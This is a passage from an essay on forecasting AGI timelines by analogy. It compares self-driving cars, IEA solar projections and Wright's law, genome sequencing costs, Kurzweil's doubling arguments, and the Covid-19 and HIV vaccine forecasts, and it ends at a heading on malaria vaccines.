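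Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's cars go about 99.5% of their miles without a remote-assistance stop (two nines) and 99.9994% without a collision (five nines). Waymo could start commercial service with only two nines on the first measure because a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop safely and wait for a person to help. Much office work allows the same arrangement, so an AI could be useful there long before it is reliable enough to work alone. It would not count as AGI under a definition like Bouchard's, which lists reliability among the unsolved problems.

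Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also compared language models to self-driving cars. A Tesla can look as if it does everything and still have a long way to go in reliability, and he thinks language models may be in the same position. He has also pointed out that teenagers need little practice to learn to drive, which suggests to him that today's training methods lack something that human learning has. The usual reply is that a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move. If Sutskever is right, more work on current methods will improve reliability only slowly until someone finds what they lack.

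Karpathy had used the analogy for a different purpose in his 2024 essay *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, which presents driving as an early example of "the societal dynamics of increasing automation". He returned to this with Patel, asking how the law and insurers will treat AI that does other jobs, and what the equivalent of people putting traffic cones on Waymo cars will be. These questions are much more relevant to how fast AI spreads through society than to when someone builds AGI.

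### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks's 2019 post argues that AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars because driving is the easier problem. A human-level AI ought to be able to drive a car, but a car can drive itself without human-level intelligence. Urmson had just said that driverless cars would take "30 to 50 years" to join the traffic, which means 2049 to 2069. Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far away, and he believed it was much further. He had given 2200 as his date in a survey of 18 AI experts for a book. The average answer was 2099, and Brooks thought even that was wildly optimistic.

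Some definitions of AGI require only intellectual work, so a system could meet them without being able to drive. But a general intelligence that couldn't learn to drive, given a suitable car, would be strange.

The figure of 30 to 50 years is a bigger problem. A commenter on the post found a fuller version of Urmson's remark, in which he expected small-scale deployments within five years and then a phase-in "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant Level 5 was that far off. But the remark describes how long the cars will take to spread, which puts no lower bound on how long the technology takes to invent. Urmson was about right on small-scale deployments, though elsewhere he was too optimistic, expecting tens of thousands of these cars on the road within five years.

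If AGI would be able to drive, then anyone who thinks AGI might arrive in 2035 should also think Level 5 self-driving might arrive by then. Urmson was estimating how long engineers working on driving would take to solve it. Using his estimate to rule out early AGI assumes that AGI won't arrive before they finish and solve it for them.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks deserves credit for putting dates on his views. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions and promised to mark them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. These are the main ones about driverless taxis:

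| Prediction | No earlier than | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Service in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct, since Waymo had five in 2025 |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very likely correct |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Disputed, since Waymo's San Francisco service looked like this by 2024 |
| Service on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

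Brooks's predictions have held up much better than the executives' have. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he made his 50-city prediction easier to disprove by agreeing to count services with remote operators. He still called it safe, and Waymo would have to go from 15 cities to 50 in about 14 months to prove him wrong.

However, a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because it is correct no matter how late the event happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 they were below 8.5%. He marks the prediction as correct but admits that it was probably "wildly optimistic". Getting such a prediction right therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster knows when something will happen.

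The disputed row in the table is the one prediction that could have counted against Brooks. He concedes that, eight years before his predicted date, Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he described, but he doesn't count it because people help the cars. His reason is fair, since in 2018 everyone was talking about cars that needed no help. But passengers can't tell the difference, and anyone who used his list to predict when they could hail a driverless car in San Francisco would have been badly wrong. The same dispute could easily arise over AGI if systems do most people's jobs with help from a few people.

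### Are there four clocks?

In August 2026 Brooks tried to turn these lessons into a general account. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates four processes that people confuse:

- New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes far longer.
- Hype can go from nothing to everywhere within a year.
- Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
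- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale.

He uses self-driving cars as an example of how slowly hardware is deployed. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987 and rode in Waymo's predecessor in 2012, and in 2026 he still considers the self-driving fleet tiny.

Separating the research, deployment and economic clocks is useful because forecasters must then say which event a date refers to. AGI, defined as an AI with certain abilities, belongs on the research clock, while its effect on jobs and growth belongs on the deployment and economic clocks. Brooks himself confuses the deployment clock with the research clock in his 2019 argument.

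The lengths of the four clocks are less useful. Brooks supports them with examples like the operating system Linux, and gives no rule for telling in advance which technologies will be quicker. His January scorecard includes an exception. SpaceX's total of Falcon 9 rocket launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years, a rate he hadn't foreseen for such complex hardware. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that only the reader's wish to be special supported it. His answer closely resembles Yudkowsky's third mark of reference class tennis, which is citing the class to end the discussion. Brooks could have answered with dates, since the reader had asked about a measurable trend.

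### Is other work like driving?

Some people who expect AGI soon reply that cars are a poor comparison because a car must be extremely reliable to be useful, since its mistakes can kill people, while a draft report with an error is still useful. Karpathy accepts this for casual programming but not for serious software, where one mistake could expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and that a coding agent would get through seven years of work much faster than a person. This is a good argument against letting agents run unsupervised. But programmers can catch mistakes by testing code before they release it, whereas a driver can't undo a bad turn.

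Patel also suggested that much of the decade-long delay went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down another road. Today's models already have much of this, he suggested, so putting one into a new job might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability developers get without extra work, but he agreed that a special-purpose system may be harder to develop in one respect, since it can't build on a more general one.

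The last reply is that self-driving cars spread slowly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Each car has to be built, charged and cleaned, and California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. Running another copy of a language model doesn't require a new vehicle or a depot. Karpathy immediately agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

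This explains why Waymo has 4,000 cars and not four million, but it doesn't explain the earlier delay. When Brooks wrote in May 2019, he knew of no trial on public roads that had run without a safety person in the vehicle. The promised dates were already passing by then, mainly because the cars weren't good enough. That earlier delay is the part of the history that is relevant to forecasting AGI, and it supports the sceptics.

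### Late, but no longer missing

In 2019 sceptics could cite self-driving cars as a technology that hadn't arrived, but robot taxis have arrived since then. San Francisco got a robot taxi service open to the public about four years after 2020, the date Urmson had hoped for. Individual companies could still fail. Cruise, a General Motors company that once led the market, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and closed the next year.

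Musk promised a private car whose owner could sleep at the wheel, and by that standard self-driving is seven years overdue. Karpathy takes a similar view, telling Patel that he wouldn't even say self-driving took a decade, because for him it isn't finished until people no longer need driving licences.

Self-driving therefore no longer belongs in the same class as commercial fusion, which has not supplied power to anyone, but it doesn't belong with solar power either. It best supports a moderate delay between demonstration and public service, about ten years from Karpathy's flawless ride in 2014 to a service open to the public in 2024. The same delay gives different dates for AGI depending on which demonstration counts as the start. Ten years from the systems that led Zoellner to declare AGI in 2022 is 2032, which most people in this debate would call a short timeline.

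## How did solar power outrun its forecasts?

People who expect AGI soon often answer the fusion analogy with solar power, because solar grew far faster than its best-known projections. They usually cite a single chart by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. Hoekstra collected the solar projections in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the main yearly report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. He plotted them against the solar capacity the world actually added each year.

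On the chart, the line for actual additions climbs steeply, while each projection starts near the latest actual figure and then runs roughly flat. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) describes a version of the chart covering 13 editions, and quotes Hoekstra's summary that every edition since 2002 had assumed solar would "hardly grow or even contract".

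Analysts measure solar capacity in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though a gigawatt of panels produces that much only in strong sun. The actual additions below come from a research programme under the IEA. *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (de l'Epine, 2026) lists them by year from 2010, when the world added 17 GW. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) compares the IEA's 2015 and 2024 editions. The other projections come from Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*.

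| IEA projection | What it contained | What happened | Source of projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 edition | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 | Evans and Viisainen |
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW added that year, levelling off from 2017 | 77 GW added in 2016, 103 GW in 2017 | Business Insider |
| 2018 edition | Additions down to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 109 GW added in 2018, 698 GW in 2025 | pv magazine |
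| 2024 edition | Over 16,000 GW in total by 2050 | Open, with about 3,000 GW by the end of 2025 | Evans and Viisainen |

The 2015 edition projected 1,405 GW of solar capacity in 2050, a level the world reached 27 years early. The projection implied that capacity would grow by an average of less than 35 GW a year after subtracting retired panels, but the world had already added 51 GW in 2015.

Counts of the solar capacity added in 2025 vary. The IEA first published 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and later 634 GW. The industry group SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW. All three figures are more than six times the 90 GW in the 2018 edition.

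A reader named James Wimberley commented on pv magazine's article about that edition that he could do better with a toy model that just extends the growth rate of the last five years. His model would have been more accurate. Yearly additions grew by about 23% a year between 2013 and 2018, and at that rate they would have reached about 480 GW in 2025. That is too low by a third, while the 2018 edition, which projected a slow decline in additions from about 100 GW, was too low by a factor of about seven.

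### Is a scenario a forecast?

In its defence, the IEA says it wasn't forecasting. The 2024 edition states that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast", and the agency describes its scenarios as a way to inform decision-makers, not to predict what they will do. The scenario in Hoekstra's chart estimates how much solar power the world would install if governments kept roughly the policies they already had. Many governments later adopted more generous policies, so some of the gap isn't an error.

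But the scenarios with stronger policies were too low as well. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of editions since 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar. If surprising new policies explained the whole gap, those scenarios should have been close to the actual growth.

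The IEA also publishes short-term forecasts, which it does call forecasts, and it has had to raise those too. Evans (2021), in *'Exceptional new normal'*, reports that in May 2021 the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar by more than 25% after only six months. Its figure for 2021 was by then nearly 40% above the one it had published a year earlier. (Some of this was a correction, since the agency had expected the pandemic to do more damage than it did.)

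Greenpeace's solar projections were also consistently too low, according to a *Nature Energy* analysis described in Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*. Greenpeace had no apparent motive to underestimate solar power. This weakens the charge by some critics, reported in DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), that the IEA deliberately kept its numbers low for political reasons.

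In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, energy researcher Jonathan Koomey looked for the fault in the IEA's model by comparing three of its 2018 scenarios. Renewing policies that would otherwise expire raised yearly installations in 2040 by about half, and adopting more ambitious policies roughly doubled them again. He concluded that the model treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar power.

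This makes the flat lines hard to explain. If policy had produced a decade of exponential growth, keeping the same policies should produce more, but in the IEA's scenario growth stopped as soon as the projection began. Koomey suspected that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much variable power a grid could take. He and his colleagues had earlier found three layers of such limits in the US government's energy model, which held back wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes.

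Koomey inferred this from the model's results, not its code, and he admitted that such limits wouldn't explain why projected growth stopped immediately. At least one cause of the low forecasts was the IEA's assumptions about the cost of borrowing money to build wind and solar plants. When it revised them in 2020, its projections rose significantly.

### Wright's law

Koomey's other objection was about cost. For many mass-produced goods, the cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, meaning the total number ever made. This is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, an engineer who described it for aircraft in 1936. The percentage is the experience rate, and

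cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − experience rate)ⁿ.

Koomey puts solar's experience rate at 20–25%, which is high, partly because factories make panels in such large numbers. Take 23%. A panel that costs $100 today costs $77 after one doubling, $59 after two and $46 after three. The cost reaches half after

n = log(0.5) ÷ log(0.77) ≈ 2.65 doublings,

by which time factories have made about 6.3 times as many panels as at the start.

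By the end of 2018 the world had installed about 500 GW. Adding another 100 GW a year for two decades, as in the flat lines, would have raised the total to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings. At a 23% experience rate, the cost would have fallen by about 45%. A product that becomes 45% cheaper would normally sell faster, especially when it competes with coal and gas.

Wright's law ties cost declines to doublings of total capacity rather than to time, and doublings come quickly while the total is small. Solar capacity grew from about 40 GW in 2010 to nearly 800 GW in 2020, doubling every 2.3 years. The next doubling, from 3,000 GW to 6,000 GW, would take about five years at the pace in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). If the experience rate stays the same, costs will then fall less than half as fast per year as they did in the 2010s.

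### How wrong were the cost projections?

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,905 old projections of solar costs with what happened. The projections came from nine teams that run integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate and help to inform the UN's climate reports. The average projected fall in the cost of a solar installation between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

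An installation that cost $100 in 2010 cost about $20 in 2020. It would have cost $77 at the average projected rate of decline, and more than $53 at even the most optimistic one.

Many of these models already used Wright's law, but their builders had added restrictions. Some set a floor on costs, and others limited how fast solar could spread. They added these restrictions because investors in many of the models know the future perfectly and would otherwise build solar plants implausibly fast. But costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for having them. This gives some support to Koomey's suspicion about the IEA, though it concerns a different group of models.

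A 2010 forecast based on the experience curve alone came far closer to the solar costs of 2020 than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models. One success could be luck, so researchers tested the method on historical data for 50 technologies. They fitted the curve using only the data available at various past dates, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Not all of the roughly 6,000 forecasts were close, but the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

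When Way and colleagues tested the method on solar power, they gave it the actual later deployment figures. The test shows only how well the method can predict the cost of panels when future deployment is already known, and deployment is what the IEA got so wrong.

It also accounted for most of the surprise in cost. At a 23% experience rate, a single doubling would give the average projection of $77, but there were more than four doublings in that decade. A forecaster who knew the number of doublings in advance and used the same rate would have predicted about $33, which is still too high but much closer to the actual $20.

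Wright's law also helps only with technologies that are already improving. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago. Capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and burying it hasn't become cheaper in 50 years, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar counts as an improving technology because of its measured record, so no forecaster could have applied Wright's law to it before that record existed.

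### The solar chart in the AI debate

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used Hoekstra's chart in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that first looks exponential and later flattens, as the number of people infected in an epidemic does. Sceptics often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, so AI progress may level off before it becomes alarming. Alexander agrees that it must level off at some point, but he objects to assuming that this will happen just when someone is drawing the graph.

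Alexander ranks three cases of people predicting too early that a trend would level off. United Nations projections in which the fall in birth rates slows come third, and the *World Energy Outlook* on solar power (which he mistakenly calls the "World Energy Organization") comes second. A team at the Wharton business school comes first, for fitting a flattening curve to AI progress in early 2026 that the next AI model exceeded. He concludes that anyone who predicts a plateau should give either a model of what will cause it or a reason to reject a simple default, which he bases on how long the trend has already lasted.

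The solar case supports asking for a reason when someone predicts a slowdown. Year after year, the IEA projected that growth would stop, without a good explanation of why it would stop that year. An amateur who extrapolated from a five-year growth rate would have made better forecasts. A sceptic who says only that AI progress has to slow down eventually is making the same kind of forecast as the IEA.

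But we can't learn from this case how often people who predict a plateau are wrong. Alexander picked his three examples because the prediction failed, and his own essay includes a case where growth did stop. The airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h. Nuclear power is an even better example. According to Way and colleagues, it was growing in the 1970s at a rate similar to solar's in recent decades. It then levelled off, so flat projections from that period would look wise now.

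The two trends also concern different things. Companies have sold solar cells since 1958, and the IEA misjudged how many people would buy them, not whether they worked. In Brooks's terms, this was a mistake about the deployment clock, whereas the arrival of AGI belongs on the research clock. The solar record therefore better supports the claim that AI could become cheap and widespread sooner than experts expect than the claim that anyone will soon build a system with abilities no current system has.

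### Solar additions are about to fall

Alexander also writes, incorrectly, that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Additions shrank slightly in 2012, grew by only 5% in 2019 and jumped by 77% in 2023.

Forecasters now expect annual solar installations to fall. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA forecasts 547 GW of new solar capacity for 2026, down 14% from its count for 2025, and that the research company BloombergNEF forecasts 556 GW. Both attribute the fall to China, which changed its rules in 2025 so that solar and wind producers must sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices. BloombergNEF expects China to install 37% less in 2026 than in 2025.

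Wimberley's toy model would have failed badly here. Solar additions grew by about 37% a year between 2020 and 2025, and extending that growth gives around 950 GW for 2026. If additions instead fall by 14%, they will total about 600 GW by the same count.

The IEA expects additions to recover to 632 GW by 2030, almost exactly the 2025 level. Forecasters can explain the slowdown this time, so the forecast's resemblance to the flat lines on Hoekstra's chart isn't enough reason to dismiss it. BloombergNEF adds that several large markets are nearing saturation and that solar plants have to switch off for more hours to protect the grid. BloombergNEF's latest error was an overestimate rather than an underestimate, since as recently as August it had forecast 649 GW for 2026.

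The fall may still be a pause. According to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), SolarPower Europe expected a smaller fall and argued that it wasn't a structural slowdown, because installations were growing everywhere outside China and were set to rise by 48% in the Middle East and Africa. Whichever view is right, the change in China's rules was a better guide to 2026 than the trend line or the IEA's past mistakes, which fits Armstrong's advice to look for the mechanism.

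### Solar power used to be late

In the 1970s, forecasters and politicians made the opposite mistake and overestimated solar power. In July 1979, President Jimmy Carter set a goal for the United States to get 20% of its energy from solar power by 2000. His administration counted hydropower, wind and wood as solar, but even with those included, the total was only about 6% of American energy in 2000. Solar panels and solar heaters supplied less than 0.1%.

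The government's target for panel prices was also far too optimistic. In 1975, a federal project at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory set out to cut prices to 50 cents per watt, in 1975 dollars, by 1985. Prices reached that level around 2010.

These were goals rather than predictions, and they depended on support that didn't last. Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, cut the solar research budget sharply. But anyone who excuses Carter's target because later policies were less generous than he hoped should also partly excuse the IEA's scenarios, which assumed less support than governments went on to provide.

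Way and colleagues find that solar costs fell by roughly 10% a year for several decades, and that solar power now costs less than a thousandth of what it did in 1958. Even so, someone listing overdue technologies in 2000 could reasonably have put solar power next to fusion. Expectations changed much more than the pace of improvement did, going from far above the trend to far below it.

Solar power is more than 26 years late by the standard of Carter's speech, but 27 years early by the standard of the IEA's 2015 edition. It produced just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. Electricity meets only about a fifth of the world's final energy demand, so solar panels supply less than 2% of that demand.

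## Do genome sequencing and vaccines belong with solar power?

People who expect AGI soon also cite genome sequencing and vaccines, usually meaning the Human Genome Project and the Covid-19 vaccines. Both beat most expert forecasts, but each comes from a field where other confident forecasts failed badly.

### The Human Genome Project

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and sequencing it means reading the order of its chemical letters, called bases. The human genome has about three billion. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy set out the US plan for reading them in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). They budgeted about $200 million a year for about 15 years, or $3 billion in all.

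Nobody could have sequenced the human genome for that price in 1990. Scientists had read about 5 million human bases, less than 0.2% of the total, at $2 to $5 each, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. One person with the best machine could read about 2,000 bases a day and would have needed 4,100 years to read them all. The planners therefore postponed large-scale sequencing until the cost fell to 50 cents a base and spent the first years on maps and better methods. They warned that improving the existing machines might not be enough.

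The Human Genome Project finished on 14 April 2003, two and a half years early. NHGRI and DOE's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) gives the cost as $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, below the planned $3 billion. By then, a finished base cost less than 9 cents.

More money in the later years probably helped. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project Funding* lists yearly funding that starts below the planned $200 million and reaches $437 million in 2003. The total since 1988 is about $3.8 billion, before adjusting for inflation. The project also had a rival from 1998, when the company Celera set out to sequence the genome first.

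However, the genome sequence called "finished" in 2003 still lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly long repeated stretches that are hard to assemble because the pieces look alike. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) filled in that 8% for every chromosome except Y, which researchers completed the next year. The 1990 plan listed the complete sequence as a goal, and by that standard the project was more than 16 years late. But the missing parts contain few genes, so 2003 is the fairer date for most purposes.

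### What a genome costs

The National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, tracked what its sequencing centres spent from 2001 to 2022. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes the series, and these are some of the main points:

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million |
| July 2008 | $750,000 |
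| January 2012 | $7,700 |
| Late 2015 | Under $1,500 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

NHGRI compares the series with Moore's law, taken as a doubling of computing power every two years. Until late 2007, the cost of a genome halved about every 20 months, slightly faster than Moore's law. It then halved about every five months until 2012. Since late 2015 it has taken more than four years to halve, which is much slower than Moore's law. (Manufacturers have since advertised genomes for $200 and then $100, but such prices usually cover only the chemicals.)

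The break in 2008 came from a change of method. The older machines read stretches of 500 to 600 bases. The newer ones read millions of far shorter fragments at once, and a computer places each fragment by matching it to a reference genome. The Human Genome Project produced that reference. NHGRI estimates that producing the first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so later genomes are cheap partly because that work had already been paid for. The series also leaves out much of the cost of checking and interpreting the results.

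Extrapolating past trends would have predicted genome sequencing costs badly. Extending the 2001–2007 trend would have given a cost of about $14,000 in 2022, 27 times the actual figure. Extending the 2007–2012 trend would have given less than a tenth of a cent. Solar costs fell much more steadily, roughly as Wright's law describes, so the two cases support different forecasting methods even though people cite them for the same conclusion.

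### Kurzweil's seven doublings

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the genome project a standard argument for expecting fast progress. In Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he recalls sceptics who pointed out that half the project's time had gone and only 1% of the work was done. Kurzweil thought that this was right on schedule, because the amount sequenced was doubling every year. Starting from 1%, yearly doubling gives

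1% → 2% → 4% → 8% → 16% → 32% → 64% → 128%,

so the work passes 100% during the seventh year. At a constant speed, by contrast, a project that took seven years to do 1% would need another 693.

The later figures fit his claim fairly well. Scientists had finished about 6% of the genome by October 1998. Walgate reports in *Public or private?* that 24% had reached full accuracy by June 2000, when President Clinton celebrated a first draft at the White House. By April 2003 the figure was 92%. The rise from 6% to 92% is just under four doublings in four and a half years.

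But the same rule implied that the last 8% would take about six weeks, and it took 19 years. Progress kept doubling while the remaining work was similar to the work already done, and stopped doubling when scientists reached the stretches of the genome their machines couldn't handle. A forecaster who looked only at the percentage finished would have had no warning of the slowdown.

The sceptics in Kurzweil's story also weren't arguing against the official plan, which had always been to do most of the sequencing late, once it was cheap. Having only 1% done at the halfway point therefore gave the planners no reason to expect failure.

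Kurzweil's argument also depends on a reliable figure for how much of the work is done. That was easy to get for the genome, which was known to have about three billion bases. It was harder for solar power, which Kurzweil discussed in the same interview using the same reasoning. He said solar output was doubling every two years and was eight doublings away from meeting all the world's energy needs, which implies a date of 2025. Elsewhere he has allowed about four more years for growth in demand. Solar's actual share of world energy in 2025 was under 2%.

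He was nearly right about the growth rate, and his main mistake was the starting point. A technology eight doublings away has 0.4% of the total, but solar panels had about 0.02% in 2009, which is about twelve doublings away. For AGI, nobody can say what 1% would be, so the argument can't give a date.

### Did medicine speed up too?

In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected it to help doctors understand and eventually treat many of the more than 4,000 known genetic diseases. When the draft genome was ready in 2000, President Clinton went further and said it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the project, expected a complete transformation of therapeutic medicine in perhaps 15 or 20 years.

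Kurzweil gave the boldest forecast. In the 2009 interview, he said that medicine had just become an information technology, so it would double in power every year and be a million times more powerful in 20 years. He expected that by about 2024, each passing year would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy. American life expectancy at birth was about 78.5 years in 2009 and about 79 in 2024.

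Scientists found disease genes quickly during the Human Genome Project. They knew fewer than 100 when it began and more than 1,400 when it ended, by NHGRI and DOE's count. Sequencing now lets doctors diagnose many rare diseases and choose drugs for some cancers. But common diseases turned out to involve many genes with small effects. In 2010, a team in Boston tested whether 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease could predict it in 19,000 women whom researchers had followed for 12 years. The variants didn't improve the predictions once the team accounted for ordinary risk factors.

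Sickle cell disease shows how long the path from gene to treatment can be. In the 1950s, long before anyone could sequence a genome, scientists identified the change in the haemoglobin protein that causes the disease. Researchers comparing many people's genomes found around 2008 that a gene called BCL11A switches off the healthy haemoglobin babies have before birth. In late 2023, Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, a treatment that edits this gene's control region so that patients make that haemoglobin again. The genome project contributed to this treatment, but approval came 20 years after the genome was sequenced and nearly 70 years after scientists found the cause of the disease.

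Collins's forecast therefore looks too optimistic, though how badly it failed depends on what counts as a transformation. Most genetic diseases still have no approved treatment. Kurzweil's forecast was wrong because he applied a trend in the cost of reading DNA to curing people. Sequencing DNA more cheaply doesn't show what a gene does or how to repair it safely. The 1990 planners, for instance, thought humans had 50,000 to 100,000 genes, but the number of protein-coding genes is about 20,000.

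### A vaccine in 326 days

Before 2020, the usual example of a fast vaccine was the one for mumps. The microbiologist Maurice Hilleman took a sample of the virus from his daughter's throat in 1963, and the vaccine got its licence in late 1967, more than four years later. The Covid-19 vaccines took less than a quarter as long:

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists' sequence of the virus becomes public | 0 |
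| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech start their large trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine works | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |

(Russia and China had authorised vaccines earlier, but without waiting for the results of large trials.)

Most forecasters expected a longer wait. In February 2020 the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the first vaccine could be ready in 18 months, which meant August 2021. Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease scientist, said in March it would take a year to a year and a half. Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, thought Fauci's estimate was ridiculously optimistic.

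Crowd forecasters also expected vaccines later than they arrived. Good Judgment, a company that pools predictions from people with strong forecasting records, asked when the United States would have distributed enough vaccine doses for 25 million people. That spring, its forecasters thought this would probably happen after March 2021, but it happened around the start of February.

Vaccines were invented sooner in 2020 than most forecasts had predicted, but some people were still too optimistic. Sarah Gilbert, who led the work on Oxford University's vaccine, said in April that she was 80% confident of having one by September, and Britain authorised it on 30 December. The US government also missed its deployment target, vaccinating about 3 million people by the end of the year instead of the 20 million it had hoped for.

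Most of the research came before the 326 days. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, and scientists had worked on the idea for about three decades. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to alter mRNA so that it no longer set off harmful inflammation. Others developed fatty particles to carry it into cells. After the outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, researchers learned which protein a vaccine should copy and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna and its government partners could therefore settle on a design within two days of seeing the new sequence.

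Companies also overlapped steps they usually take one after another. They planned large trials before the small ones had ended, and manufactured doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. That would normally be reckless spending, but governments took on much of the risk. The United States paid for Moderna's trials and manufacturing, and in July it promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation.

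High infection rates shortened the trials. To measure how well a vaccine works, researchers have to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. Pfizer's trial gave about half of its 43,000 volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo. By mid-November, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and 8 in the vaccine group. As the groups were about the same size,

efficacy = 1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%.

If the virus had been spreading a tenth as fast, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long, or ten times as many volunteers, to collect those 170 cases. A forecaster using the record of earlier vaccines could have allowed for the fast spread, the money and the parallel work, because all three were visible by the summer of 2020.

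### The HIV vaccine

The best-known failed vaccine forecast dates from 23 April 1984, when the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. Her written statement, which McGinnis (1984), an official in her department, sent to colleagues, said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". People often misreport this as a promise of a vaccine within two years. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper of the same day, also estimates that clinical testing would start in about two years.

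The distinction disappeared within days, when NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that a vaccine "might be developed within two years". Heckler later remembered it that way too. A project hosted by National History Day, an American schools competition, quotes her as saying that Robert Gallo, the scientist behind the discovery, had told her two years and that this proved "totally incorrect".

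The first US government trial of an HIV vaccine began in August 1987, so Heckler's written forecast was off by only 16 months. The forecast people remember is still unmet more than 40 years later, because no HIV vaccine has been licensed anywhere. In 1997 Clinton set a goal of developing one within a decade. According to IAVI (2021), a non-profit that works on HIV vaccines, a trial with 5,400 volunteers began the next year. It failed in 2003. A trial in Thailand reported 31% protection in 2009, but a similar vaccine failed in South Africa in 2020.

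In the same statement, Heckler also said she hoped a blood test for the virus would be widely available in about six months. US regulators licensed the first one in March 1985, a little over ten months later. The test and the vaccine relied on the same discovery and the same scientists, who faced the same political pressure. But the test only had to detect antibodies, which the laboratory could already do, while the vaccine had to produce a kind of immunity that nobody had seen.

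HIV copies itself into the DNA of the cells it infects, where the immune system can't easily find it, and it mutates very quickly. Almost nobody clears the infection without treatment, so vaccine researchers have had no natural recovery to imitate. Most people recover from Covid-19, which was good evidence early in 2020 that a vaccine was possible.

There was also a warning sign in 1984, when the government's background paper reported that about 90% of the AIDS patients tested had high levels of antibodies to the virus. Those antibodies made the blood test possible but weren't curing the patients, which should have made people doubt that a vaccine could work simply by producing more of them. Some people did have doubts at the time, including the science journalist Judith Randal, whose column MIT Technology Review recalls.

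HIV prevention eventually improved without a vaccine. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the more than 2,000 young women who received twice-yearly injections of the drug lenacapavir caught HIV. Someone who had forecast "an injection that prevents HIV" instead of "an HIV vaccine" could now compare that forecast with an actual date, though the date would still be decades after 1984.

### The malaria vaccine

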